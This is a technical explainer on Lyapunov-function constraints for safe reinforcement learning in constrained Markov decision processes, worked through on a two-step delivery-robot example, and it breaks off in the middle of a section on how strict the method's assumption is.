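# Lyapunov constraints for safe reinforcement learning: what they guarantee in finite problems and what is lost with policy gradients

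## Constrained decision problems and the demand for safety during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to keep a long-run cost low. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some kind of harm, such as collisions or damage to a robot, within limits. A common formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the agent must minimise a task cost while keeping the expected total of a second cost under a budget.

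An agent that learns by acting has to try many policies before it finds a good one, and each of them can do damage. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method meant to keep every one of these policies within the budget. The method uses Lyapunov functions, a tool from control theory, to turn the budget into a separate condition at each state. The paper's proof covers problems with finitely many states and known probabilities. A follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), adapted the algorithms to agents that adjust neural networks by gradient steps, but the proof does not apply to them.

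### States, actions and expected costs

In a Markov decision process, the agent is in a state x, picks an action a, incurs a cost c(x,a) and moves to a next state x′ with probability P(x′|x,a), which depends only on the current state and action. Each run starts in a fixed state x₀ and stops at a terminal state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of taking each action a in each state x. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

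Suppose a delivery robot's route has two legs. The robot can cover each leg slowly or fast, and when it goes fast, it sometimes ends up in a hazard, H.

| State | Action | Task cost | Constraint cost | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | slow | 4 | 0 | B |
| A (start) | fast | 1 | 0 | B with probability 0.8, H with 0.2 |
| B | slow | 4 | 0 | end |
| B | fast | 1 | 0 | end with probability 0.5, H with 0.5 |
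| H | none to choose | 4 | 1 | end |

Later costs count in full here, with no discount.

The value function Vπ(x) is the expected total cost from state x onwards under policy π. For the policy that always goes slowly, V(H) = 4, V(B) = 4 and V(A) = 8. The Q-function Qπ(x,a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state x and following π afterwards. At B, going fast costs 1 and leads to the hazard half the time, so Q(B, fast) = 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is less than the 4 for going slowly. Textbooks usually maximise rewards instead, as Murphy does in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). With costs, the signs flip and every maximum becomes a minimum.

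### The Bellman operator

The Bellman operator takes a guess at future cost and returns a better-informed one: this step's cost plus the expected guess at the next state. For a policy π and any per-step cost h, Chow and colleagues write it as

Tπ,h[V](x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · ( h(x,a) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · V(x′) ),

with V equal to zero at the terminal state. Putting c in place of h gives the operator for the task cost, and putting in the constraint cost d gives the one for harm. The value function is the guess that the operator leaves unchanged. Suppose the robot always goes fast and the first guess is zero everywhere. Successive applications give 1, then 2.6, then 4.2 for state A, and 4.2 is the correct value.

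Much of the theory relies on two properties of this operator. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (Nanda and Chen, 2026) sets out both for the discounted case. The operator is monotone, meaning that if one guess is at least as high as another in every state, it remains so after the operator is applied to both. The operator is also a contraction. If each step into the future multiplies costs by a discount factor γ below 1, one application shrinks the largest gap between two guesses to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated application converges to the same value function from any starting point.

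Without a discount, a single application may not shrink the gap between two guesses. Suppose they differ by 1 at A, B and H. After one application they still differ by 1 at A, because A always leads to a state where the guesses also differed by 1. After three applications they agree everywhere, since no run of the robot lasts longer than three steps. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes this as a contraction over several stages, which holds when every policy eventually terminates and can fail otherwise. For example, adding a free "wait" action at B that leads back to B would break it. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) proves a related result for a single terminating policy: the gap shrinks at every application if it is measured in a suitable way. For the robot, one such measure divides the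 gap at A by 3 and the gap at B by 2. The largest of the rescaled gaps then falls by at least a third each time, whatever the policy. Chow and colleagues ensure contraction by assuming a fixed upper limit on the length of any run, much like the time-outs in most training set-ups.

### The budget, and what "safe" means

A CMDP adds two ingredients: a constraint cost d(x) ≥ 0, charged in each state, and a budget d₀. Write Cπ(x₀) for the expected total task cost from the start and Dπ(x₀) for the expected total constraint cost. The problem is then

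minimise Cπ(x₀) over all policies π, subject to Dπ(x₀) ≤ d₀.

A policy that meets the inequality is feasible, or safe. For the robot let d₀ = 0.4. If it goes fast with probability p at A and with probability q at B, its expected cost and harm are

C = 8 − 3p − q + 0.2pq and D = 0.2p + 0.5q − 0.1pq.

| Policy | Cost | Harm | Within the budget of 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow at A, slow at B | 8 | 0 | yes |
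| slow at A, fast at B | 7 | 0.5 | no |
| fast at A, slow at B | 5 | 0.2 | yes |
| fast at A, fast at B | 4.2 | 0.6 | no |
| fast at A, fast half the time at B | 4.6 | 0.4 | yes, exactly |

The last row is the optimal policy. Tossing a coin at B lets it beat the best feasible deterministic policy, whose cost is 5. Such randomising is typical. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that optimal policies for CMDPs are stochastic, unlike those for ordinary decision problems.

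"Safe" has a weak meaning here, because the constraint limits the average harm over runs but not the harm in any particular run or step. A run of the robot has harm 0 if it avoids the hazard and harm 1 if it hits it. Under the optimal policy, 40 per cent of runs hit the hazard, so the average harm is 0.4. This is within the budget of 0.4, and the policy is feasible even though every harmful run is well over that budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways to formalise a safety constraint, several of them much stricter. One requires the cost at every step to stay below a threshold with probability one. With any threshold below 1, the robot's only feasible policy would be to always go slowly.

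Limits on the probability of harm are closer to CMDP constraints. If d is 1 for each visit to a hazard and 0 otherwise, the chance of at least one visit cannot exceed the expected number of visits, so a budget of 0.4 visits also caps that chance at 0.4. The converse fails. A policy that hits hazards five times in one run out of ten, and never in the other nine, has a 0.1 chance of harm but an expected 0.5 visits, which exceeds the budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the two kinds of constraint as related but not equivalent. An engineer who cares only about the first collision can add a flag to the state that records whether one has happened, and set d to 0 after that. Chow and colleagues show that this turns the probability limit into an ordinary CMDP constraint.

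Safety during training means that every policy the agent executes while it learns is feasible, not only the final one. Chow and colleagues motivate this requirement with a robot whose actions, exploratory or not, could wreck its hardware. Even training that meets the requirement can cause substantial harm. A thousand training runs at the limit of the robot's budget would result in about 400 visits to the hazard. The agent also needs a feasible policy to start from, called the baseline here. For the robot, always going slowly is a suitable baseline.

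### Three ways to improve a policy

Policy iteration alternates two steps. The agent computes Vπ, the value of its current policy, and then switches in every state to the greedy action, the one with the lowest Q-value. The new policy π′ cannot be worse, because applying its Bellman operator once to Vπ gives a value no higher than Vπ in any state. Monotonicity preserves that inequality under further applications, which converge to Vπ′. As *Reinforcement Learning* explains, a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure must stop, and it stops at an optimal one. Neither step uses the budget. If the robot starts from always slow, going fast has a Q-value of 3 instead of 4 at B and 5 instead of 8 at A. The robot therefore switches both actions at once, and its expected harm rises from 0 to 0.6 in one iteration.

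Q-learning does not need the transition probabilities. After each observed step from x to x′ under action a, the agent moves its estimate Q(x,a) a little towards c(x,a) + min Q(x′,a′), where the minimum is over the actions a′ available at x′. The method is called "off-policy" because the data may come from any policy, including an old one. With a table of values, suitably shrinking step sizes and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, the estimates converge to those of an optimal policy. The need for repeated visits is a problem for safety, because the robot can only learn what driving fast at B does by trying it, and half of the tries end in the hazard.

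Policy gradient methods replace the table of actions with a policy described by adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. They estimate the gradient of the expected cost with respect to θ and adjust θ to reduce that cost. The policy gradient theorem expresses this gradient as an average, over the states and actions that the agent visits, of Q(x,a) times the gradient of log π(a|x), so the agent can estimate it from its own runs. If the robot treats p and q as its parameters, starts from always slow and uses a step size of 0.3, two exact gradient steps take it to p = 1 and q = 0.546, where the expected harm is 0.418. Nanda and Chen observe that the contraction property is not naturally visible when one treats learning as continuous optimisation over policies. They recover it for natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient, by showing that with a table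 of values this method amounts to a smoothed and averaged form of policy iteration.

### Solving for visit frequencies

CMDPs had two standard solutions long before 2018, and Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, treated both in 1998 for problems that eventually terminate. One of them is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The product pq in the formulas above shows that cost and harm are not linear in the action probabilities. They become linear in the visit frequencies ρ(x,a), the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state x. The frequencies must balance, meaning that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters:

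- ρ(A, slow) + ρ(A, fast) = 1
- ρ(B, slow) + ρ(B, fast) = ρ(A, slow) + 0.8 ρ(A, fast)
- ρ(H) = 0.2 ρ(A, fast) + 0.5 ρ(B, fast)

The budget then adds one linear inequality, ρ(H) ≤ 0.4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point for the general case.

This form makes the optimum easy to check. Substituting the balance equations into the total cost gives 8 − 3u − w, where u = ρ(A, fast) and w = ρ(B, fast), and the harm is 0.2u + 0.5w. Going fast therefore reduces the cost by 3/0.2 = 15 per unit of harm at A and by 1/0.5 = 2 at B, so the robot should use its harm budget at A first. Going fast there every time uses 0.2 of the budget, and the remaining 0.2 allows w = 0.4. Since the robot reaches B in 80 per cent of runs, it should go fast in half of those, for a total cost of 8 − 3 − 0.4 = 4.6.

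Where the linear programme applies, safety during training is not a problem, because all the computation happens before the robot moves. But the programme needs a finite list of states and actions, which a robot that steers by camera images does not have. It uses one variable for each state-action pair, and Chow and colleagues estimate that the computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of pairs. The programme also needs the transition probabilities, and errors in them can make the policy's actual expected harm differ from the computed value. If fast driving at A led to the hazard with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the policy just computed would have an expected harm of 0.475. A learning agent has to estimate these probabilities from runs, and the linear programme does not specify how to behave safely while collecting the data.

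### Putting a price on harm

The Lagrangian method extends to learning much more readily. It replaces the budget with a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of harm, the Lagrange multiplier, and looks for a balance point of

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of Cπ(x₀) + λ · (Dπ(x₀) − d₀).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary decision problem with per-step cost c + λd, so any of the methods above can solve it. The usual procedure, called primal-dual, alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ. It raises λ when the policy exceeds the constraint limit and lowers λ when the policy is below it.

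For the robot, the correct multiplier is λ = 2. Below 2, the best policy is fast everywhere, with harm 0.6. Between 2 and 15 it is fast at A and slow at B, with harm 0.2, and above 15 it is always slow. Suppose λ starts at 0 and each round adds 1.5 times (harm − budget) to it. The first seven policies all go fast everywhere and break the budget. λ then reaches 2.1, the robot goes slow at B, λ falls back to 1.8, and the two policies alternate forever. Starting with a high λ only delays this, because λ keeps falling while harm is below the budget. Even the exact multiplier does not determine the policy. At λ = 2, as long as the robot goes fast at A, every choice of q at B gives the same total of 4.6, including the infeasible choices above one half.

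With two decisions and exact best responses, the cycle is unusually stark, but it also appears in larger experiments. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports a primal-dual policy gradient method that oscillates, so even its last policy violates the constraint. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such cycles to the multiplier's delayed response, which makes the penalty first too weak and then too strong, so the policies alternate between violating the constraint and being too cautious.

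The theorems behind these methods often concern an average over all the rounds. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that, for a close relative of the procedure, the average violation goes to zero but the violations of the individual policies need not. The robot's two alternating policies have an average harm of (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 and an average cost of 4.6, so an operator who flipped a coin between them before every run would be running an optimal policy. An operator who picked one at random and kept it would have an even chance of having an unsafe robot. Lu and colleagues raise this objection to mixtures of past policies, and add that someone has to store all of them. Their remedy includes a quadratic penalty on violations and brings the final policy within any chosen tolerance ε of the optimum and of the constraint,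 after a number of rounds that grows as 1/ε². This is an improvement for deployment, but it gives no assurance about the policies that the agent ran earlier in training, and Mestres and colleagues still list primal-dual methods among those that generally do not guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout learning.

A cruder approach does keep every policy feasible throughout learning. It divides the budget by the maximum length of a run and allows no state more than that share of expected harm at the next step. The robot's runs last at most three steps, so its allowance is 0.133 per step, which permits fast driving two thirds of the time at A and about 27 per cent of the time at B. But the best policy that obeys this rule has a cost of 5.77 and uses only 0.249 of the budget of 0.4. Chow and colleagues, who describe the rule as one of their baselines, object that it can be far more stringent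 than the original constraint. A Lyapunov function also imposes a condition at every state, but that condition accounts for the harm still to come.

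## How a condition at each state bounds the total harm

The budget in a CMDP applies to a whole run, but an agent chooses one action at a time. A Lyapunov function turns the budget into a condition on each step by assigning each state an allowance for the harm still to come. If the starting state's allowance is within the budget, and each step's harm plus the expected allowance at the next state never exceeds the current allowance, the policy's expected total harm stays within the budget.

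### The Lyapunov function and the policies it allows

Chow and colleagues start from a feasible baseline policy πB. A Lyapunov function for this baseline is a function L of the state with three properties:

- L(x) ≥ 0 in every state, and L = 0 at the terminal state.
- L(x₀) ≤ d₀.
- d(x) + Σₐ πB(a|x) Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′) ≤ L(x) in every non-terminal state x.

The left side of the last inequality is the Bellman operator for harm, applied to L. The Lyapunov constraint is the same inequality with a new policy π in place of πB and the same L. Chow and colleagues write F_L for the set of policies that satisfy this constraint in every state, and call these policies L-induced. F_L is never empty because it contains the baseline πB.

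For the delivery robot with a budget of 0.4 and a baseline of going slowly everywhere, any L with L(H) ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ L(B) ≤ L(A) ≤ 0.4 is a Lyapunov function. Here are three, chosen by hand, with the fast driving each allows.

| L(A) | L(B) | L(H) | Fast at A | Fast at B | Lowest cost in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | always | never | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | always | up to half the time | 4.6 |
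| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | never | up to 80% of the time | 7.2 |

At B, going fast with probability q leads to the hazard with probability 0.5q, so the constraint is 0.5q × 1 ≤ L(B). A higher L(B) allows more fast driving at B. But L(B) also appears on the left side of the constraint at A, because A leads to B, so any allowance for harm given to B is no longer available at A. The second function happens to divide the allowance in the best way, and its set contains the optimal policy. Chow and colleagues point out that F_L need not contain an optimal policy in general. But every policy in it is feasible, whichever L one picks.

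### The safety proof

Let π be any policy in F_L, and let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the states of a run under π. The constraint at the start is

d(x₀) + E[L(x₁)] ≤ L(x₀).

The constraint also holds at x₁, whichever state that turns out to be, so L(x₁) is at least d(x₁) plus the expected value of L(x₂). Replacing L(x₁) by this smaller quantity can only lower the left side:

E[d(x₀) + d(x₁) + L(x₂)] ≤ L(x₀).

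The same replacement works at x₂, and after k steps it gives

E[d(x₀) + … + d(xₖ₋₁) + L(xₖ)] ≤ L(x₀).

*SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) presents this argument as an induction over time. The harm so far plus the expected remaining allowance never exceeds the allowance at the start, L(x₀). When the run ends, L is zero and only the harm remains. Therefore Dπ(x₀) ≤ L(x₀) ≤ d₀, and π is feasible.

Chow and colleagues give the same proof in operator notation, writing the Lyapunov constraint as Tπ,d[L] ≤ L. Because the operator is monotone, applying it repeatedly to L gives a sequence that never rises above L. Because it is also a contraction, the sequence converges to the expected harm Dπ. L(x) therefore bounds the expected harm from every state x, not only from the initial state. With a discount factor γ, as in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, the expected next value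 of L is multiplied by γ and the rest of the argument is the same.

Suppose the robot uses the second function in the table and goes fast half the time at A and a quarter of the time at B. Both choices are within the limits.

| Steps taken | Expected harm so far | Expected remaining L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0 | 0.2125 |

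The sum falls wherever the policy uses less than its allowance. Call the unused part at a state its slack, L(x) − Tπ,d[L](x). Adding up what each step of the proof gives away yields an exact formula:

Dπ(x₀) = L(x₀) − Σₓ (expected visits to x under π) × (slack at x).

Here the slack is 0.075 at A and 0.125 at B. The robot reaches B in 90 per cent of runs, so the slack there averages 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 per run. Subtracting both amounts from 0.4 gives 0.4 − 0.075 − 0.1125 = 0.2125.

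The proof does not use the baseline, which is needed only to ensure that some policy satisfies the constraints. However, the bound can fail if L is allowed to be negative. For example, if L is −0.2 at the terminal state, 0.8 at H, 0.3 at B and 0.4 at A, then going fast everywhere satisfies the inequality in every state and L(A) is within the budget, but the expected harm is 0.6.

Mhamed and Gu also limit how likely the agent is to be in a given state. Because the remaining allowance cannot exceed d₀ on average, the probability of being in state x at any given step, multiplied by L(x), is at most d₀. If L(x) is ten times d₀, the agent has at most a one-in-ten chance of being in x at that step.

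### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the inequality holds in every state the new policy can reach, that the transition probabilities and the values of L are exact, and that the agent executes the same policy that passed the check. Each of these assumptions can fail in a single state. Every row of the table starts from the second function above. Every row except the first also starts from the policy that goes fast at A and goes fast half the time at B, which uses the whole budget of 0.4.

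| Premise | Failure in one state | Actual expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| The inequality holds in every reachable state | L(H) is 0.2 instead of 1, so the checks at A and B allow going fast everywhere | 0.6 |
| The transition probabilities are exact | Going fast at B leads to the hazard with probability 0.6, not 0.5 | 0.44 |
| The values of L are exact | The robot uses L(B) = 0.25 when it decides at A, but 0.35 when it decides at B | 0.48 |
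| The agent executes the policy that passed the check | The robot goes fast at B in 55 per cent of its visits, not 50 | 0.42 |

"Reachable" in the first row means reachable under the new policy. The always-slow baseline never visits H, so an estimate of L(H) fitted to its runs could be anything. The constraints at A and B look satisfied even though the estimate at H is wrong.

The value of L that the agent uses for a state when deciding to move towards it must be the same value that constrains the agent when it arrives. A single stored table ensures this, but two separately trained estimates, or a neural network that changes between decisions, may not. L does not have to equal any particular quantity, since all three functions in the table of robot examples work.

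The last row covers exploration as well as imitation error. If an agent adds random actions to a policy that has passed the check, it executes a different policy, and that policy has to meet the constraint.

In the slack formula, a violation is negative slack, so it raises the expected harm by its size times the expected number of visits to that state. If no state violates its constraint by more than η and no run exceeds T steps, the expected harm is at most d₀ + ηT. An error of 0.01 per state could therefore add 2 to the expected harm over 200 steps. The constraints are sufficient for safety but not necessary, because slack at other states may make up for a violation. If the robot goes fast half the time at A and 60 per cent of the time at B, it violates the constraint at B, but its expected harm is 0.37, which is within the budget.

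*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* describes its policies as safe throughout training, but only when "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) write that the open problem for Lyapunov methods is still whether the certificate remains valid under function approximation and when the distribution of states shifts.

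### Why the constraint is linear

Once L is fixed, each action a in state x has a fixed number attached to it, the harm there plus the expected next allowance:

q(x,a) = d(x) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′).

The Lyapunov constraint is then Σₐ π(a|x) · q(x,a) ≤ L(x), where the left side is the average of q(x,a) weighted by the action probabilities. The constraint is linear in those probabilities and does not involve the policy's choices in any other state. With the second function, q at A is 0.25 for slow and 0.4 for fast, and the limit L is 0.4. At B, q is 0 for slow and 0.5 for fast, and the limit is 0.25.

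Chow and colleagues write the constraint relative to the baseline, which makes its meaning plainer. Subtracting the baseline's own average from both sides gives

Σₐ (π(a|x) − πB(a|x)) · q(x,a) ≤ slack of the baseline at x.

In each state, the new policy may therefore differ from the baseline as long as the extra expected harm does not exceed the slack the baseline leaves there.

The constraints are linear, so if two policies satisfy them for the same L, any mixture of the two does as well, because an average of two numbers below the limit is also below the limit. The proportions can differ from state to state, so the agent can follow one policy at A and the other at B, and the resulting policy is still feasible.

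The budget itself does not have this property. One policy always goes fast at A and goes fast half the time at B. Another goes slowly at A and goes fast 80 per cent of the time at B. Each has an expected harm of 0.4, which is the whole budget. But a robot that follows the first policy at A and the second at B has an expected harm of 0.52, because it takes the riskier behaviour at each state. The two policies come from different rows of the first table, so they do not both meet the conditions set by any single L.

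Each constraint involves only one state, so the agent can improve its policy one state at a time. Given the Q-values of the current policy, it minimises Σₐ π(a|x) · Q(x,a) in each state x, subject to one linear constraint and to the probabilities being non-negative and summing to one. This replaces the single large linear programme over all visit frequencies with a small one for each state. Each small programme always has a solution that mixes at most two actions. At B, for instance, the robot goes fast half the time and slowly the other half.

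### Cruder conditions on each state

The rule that gives each of a run's T possible steps an equal share of the budget, d₀/T, also imposes a linear condition at each state. If the start state is harmless, the rule is in fact a special case of the Lyapunov argument. Let the state include the number t of steps already taken, and set

L(x,t) = d(x) + (T − t) · d₀/T

before the end of a run. Any policy that obeys the rule satisfies the Lyapunov constraint for this L, so the same proof shows that it is safe.

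The rule is conservative because it fixes this allowance without regard to the problem. A run of the robot has at most two moves that can lead to the hazard, so the last of its three shares is never used. The rule also gives both moves the same share, although going fast at A reduces cost far more per unit of harm. The rule is even more conservative when runs are long. Chow and colleagues test their algorithms on a grid where each step onto an obstacle has a harm of 1, the budget is 5 and a run may last 200 steps. The equal share is 0.025 per step, so the agent may almost never step onto an obstacle deliberately, although the budget allows five such steps.

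A second surrogate, which Chow and colleagues trace to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, puts a floor under the estimate of future harm. It solves

V(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · max{ d₀, d(x) + Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) · V(x′) }

and accepts a policy if V(x₀) = d₀. This is safe because V is never below the true expected harm. It also makes all sufficiently safe policies tie at d₀, so the task cost can decide between them. That fits the framework of Gábor and colleagues, who compare policies on several criteria in a fixed order.

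But the floor prevents a harmless outcome from offsetting a harmful one. Suppose the robot goes fast at A and slowly at B. Its true expected harm is 0.2, half the budget of 0.4. The surrogate value is 0.4 at B, although nothing can go wrong there, and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 at A. This exceeds the budget, so the policy is ruled out, and the only policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint is to go slowly everywhere.

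Chow and colleagues call this method the super-martingale surrogate. The name is confusing because a supermartingale is normally a quantity whose expected next value is no higher than its present value, and their inequality for the surrogate is reversed. The usual definition does fit the Lyapunov construction, where the harm so far plus the remaining L never rises on average.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, found another way to turn the budget into conditions on single states. They estimate the harm that the agent has typically incurred by the time it reaches x, add the expected harm to come, and require the total to stay within d₀. Ordinary learning methods can estimate both parts, without anyone having to construct an L. But both estimates describe the old policy, so the guarantee holds only if the new policy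 is close to the old one in every state, within (d₀ − D)/(2·d_max·T²), where D is the old policy's expected harm and d_max is the largest harm in one step. For the robot starting from always slow, with T = 3, the chance of going fast may rise by about 2.2 percentage points per update. The permitted step shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the budget. Lyapunov constraints need no separate limit on step size, because they apply directly to the new policy, with L held fixed. With the right L, the robot can go from always slow to the optimal policy in a single update.

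### From stability to budgets

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is usually used to prove that a system is stable. The standard example is the kinetic energy of a ball rolling on a flat surface. Friction keeps reducing this energy, so we know the ball must eventually stop without having to compute its path. More generally, if a non-negative function of the state keeps falling as the system moves, the system settles where the function is lowest.

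Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to learning agents. Their agent switches between ready-made controllers, designed so that every available action lowers L. If each step either reaches a target set or lowers L by at least Δ, the agent must reach the target from state s within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up, because L is positive outside the target and would otherwise fall to zero or below. A second theorem covers random systems in which L has an upper limit. If each step has at least some fixed positive chance of such a drop, the agent reaches the target with probability one. Any learning algorithm can be used, since even random choices among the controllers are safe. However, the designer has to supply L from knowledge of the system, and Perkins and Barto concede that finding one may be hard and that the restriction may exclude better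 behaviour.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) deals with continuous systems whose motion is deterministic but partly unknown. If the Lyapunov function strictly decreases at each step from every point where it is below some level, except the goal, then a system that starts in that region stays there and converges to the goal. The agent learns a statistical model of the motion and checks the decrease on a grid of points, with an extra margin to cover the space between them. The guarantee holds with high probability. The theory takes the Lyapunov function as given, but the experiments use a value function, which decreases along every path as long as the cost is positive everywhere except at the goal.

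The L of Chow and colleagues is a different kind of certificate. It must fall, on average, by at least the harm of each step, but it may stay level where there is no harm. It therefore does not guarantee that the agent ever reaches a target. If waiting at B caused no harm, the robot could wait there forever without violating any constraint. The two kinds of certificate are still closely related. If each step outside a target set counts as a harm of Δ, the safety proof shows that the expected number of such steps is at most L(x₀)/Δ, which is an average version of Perkins and Barto's first theorem.

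Chow and colleagues object that earlier work in reinforcement learning relied on hand-crafted Lyapunov functions, with no principled guidelines for designing them. In a CMDP, one is always available, because the baseline's own expected harm, DπB, satisfies all three conditions. It meets the inequality exactly in every state, and it is within the budget at the start because the baseline is feasible. If the transition probabilities are known, solving a system of linear equations gives its values. For the always-slow robot, they are 0 at A, 0 at B and 1 at H. This L leaves no slack, so the robot may never go fast at A or B, and the entire budget of 0.4 goes unused. A more useful L has to distribute that budget over the states.

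## Spending the unspent budget: constructing the Lyapunov function

If L is the baseline's own expected harm, DπB, the agent can replace a baseline action only with one that leads to no more expected harm, assuming the baseline takes over afterwards. This restriction applies even when the baseline's expected harm is far below the budget, so a more useful L has to let the agent use the unused part of the budget.

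### An extra charge in each state

Chow and colleagues enlarge L by adding an auxiliary cost ε(x) to the harm in each state. The new function is the expected total of both under the baseline:

L_ε(x) = E[ Σₜ (d(xₜ) + ε(xₜ)) ], for a run that starts in x and follows πB.

The added term ε(x) does not represent any real harm. It makes L_ε(x) exceed what the baseline requires at x by exactly ε(x). This slack limits how much expected harm, measured with L_ε, a new policy may add at x.

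L_ε is a Lyapunov function if ε is never negative and L_ε(x₀) is within the budget. Write N(x) for the expected number of times per run that the baseline visits x. The second condition is then

Σₓ N(x) · ε(x) ≤ d₀ − DπB(x₀).

The right side is the baseline's unspent budget. Conversely, every Lyapunov function for the baseline has this form, because we can set ε(x) to the slack the function leaves at x. Choosing a Lyapunov function therefore means dividing the unspent budget among the states.

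The unspent budget is largest when the baseline policy causes the least harm, and Chow and colleagues suggest a harm-minimising policy as one possible baseline. With a known model, finding that policy is an ordinary decision problem with d as the cost. Mhamed and Gu object that a feasible starting policy can be hard to create without a model, and that the Lyapunov approach therefore needs a second optimiser to supply one.

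### The charge that fits the optimal policy

Lemma 1 in the paper states that, for some choice of ε, L_ε equals the expected harm of an optimal policy π\*. To see why, write D\*(x) for that harm and g(x,a) for its expected value at the next state after action a. The Bellman equation for the optimal policy is

D\*(x) = d(x) + Σₐ π\*(a|x) · g(x,a).

Now put the baseline's action probabilities in place of the optimal ones, and add a term that makes up the difference:

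D\*(x) = d(x) + ε(x) + Σₐ πB(a|x) · g(x,a), with ε(x) = Σₐ (π\*(a|x) − πB(a|x)) · g(x,a).

This is the baseline's Bellman equation for the per-step cost d + ε. Its only solution is L_ε, so L_ε = D\*. The charge ε(x) is the extra future harm from choosing the action at x as the optimal policy would rather than as the baseline would.

The difference has to be optimal minus baseline. The paper's appendix prints it the other way round, which reverses the sign of ε. The robot shows which is right. Its optimal policy goes fast at A and fast half the time at B, so D\* is 0.4 at A, 0.25 at B and 1 at H. From the always-slow baseline,

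- ε(A) = 1 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.15, because going fast at A leads to an expected D\* of 0.4 and going slowly leads to 0.25;
- ε(B) = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.25.

The two charges add up to 0.4, the whole unspent budget, and L_ε(A) = 0.4, as it should be. With the printed sign, L_ε(A) would be −0.4. The sign error does not affect the paper's later results, which depend only on the size of ε.

Setting L = D\* always admits the optimal policy, because that policy satisfies its own Bellman equation. For the robot, this is the hand-picked function from the earlier table whose lowest cost was 4.6. But ε can be negative. Suppose the baseline goes slowly at A and fast 80 per cent of the time at B, which uses the whole budget. The optimal policy is safer at B, so ε(B) = (0.5 − 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.15. The baseline's expected harm at B is 0.4, but L(B) is 0.25, so the baseline breaks its own constraint. D\* is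 therefore not a Lyapunov function for this baseline, although Chow and colleagues introduce the lemma as a way to obtain one in every case.

A non-negative ε also fails here. With no unspent budget, ε must be zero at A and B, so the constraint at A rules out going fast. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* summarises the 2018 result as allowing a non-negative ε "without loss of optimality", but this holds only for some baselines.

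### An upper bound in place of the unknown charge

Since ε depends on the optimal policy, which is what the agent is trying to find, Chow and colleagues replace it with an upper bound on its size. Let T be the maximum length of a run and D_max the largest harm in one step, so that expected harm never exceeds T · D_max. They measure the distance between the two policies at x by the total variation TV(x), which is half the sum over actions of |π\*(a|x) − πB(a|x)|. With two actions, this is just the difference in the probability of going fast. The bound is

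|ε(x)| ≤ ε\*(x) = 2 · T · D_max · TV(x).

With a discount factor γ, 1/(1−γ) takes the place of T.

Because ε\* is never negative, the baseline satisfies the Lyapunov constraint for L_ε\*. But L_ε\*(x₀) may exceed the budget, and the optimal policy may violate the constraint. For the always-slow robot, T = 3 and D_max = 1, so ε\*(A) = 6 and ε\*(B) = 3, while the exact charges are 0.15 and 0.25. L_ε\*(A) is then 9, more than twenty times the budget.

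Assumption 1 excludes both failures by requiring the baseline to be close to an optimal policy. In slightly rearranged form, it is

maxₓ ε\*(x) ≤ min{ (d₀ − DπB(x₀)) / T, D_max · (T · D_max − D̄) / (T · D_max + D̄) },

where D̄ is the largest expected harm that any policy can cause from any state.

The first term keeps the total extra cost within the unspent budget, because if the extra cost at each state is at most 1/T of that budget, the total over a run of at most T steps cannot exceed it.

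The second term keeps the optimal policy in the allowed set. Raising the charge from ε to ε\* loosens the constraint at x by ε\*(x) − ε(x). It also raises L at later states, and the optimal policy may be more likely than the baseline to move to the states where L rose most. If the two policies are close enough, the looser limit at x is enough to offset this effect.

Theorem 1 then states that, under Assumption 1, L_ε\* is a Lyapunov function and its set of allowed policies contains an optimal one.

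### How strict the assumption is

The first term alone limits the distance between the policies to

TV(x) ≤ (d₀ − DπB(x₀)) / (2 · T² · D_max) in every state.

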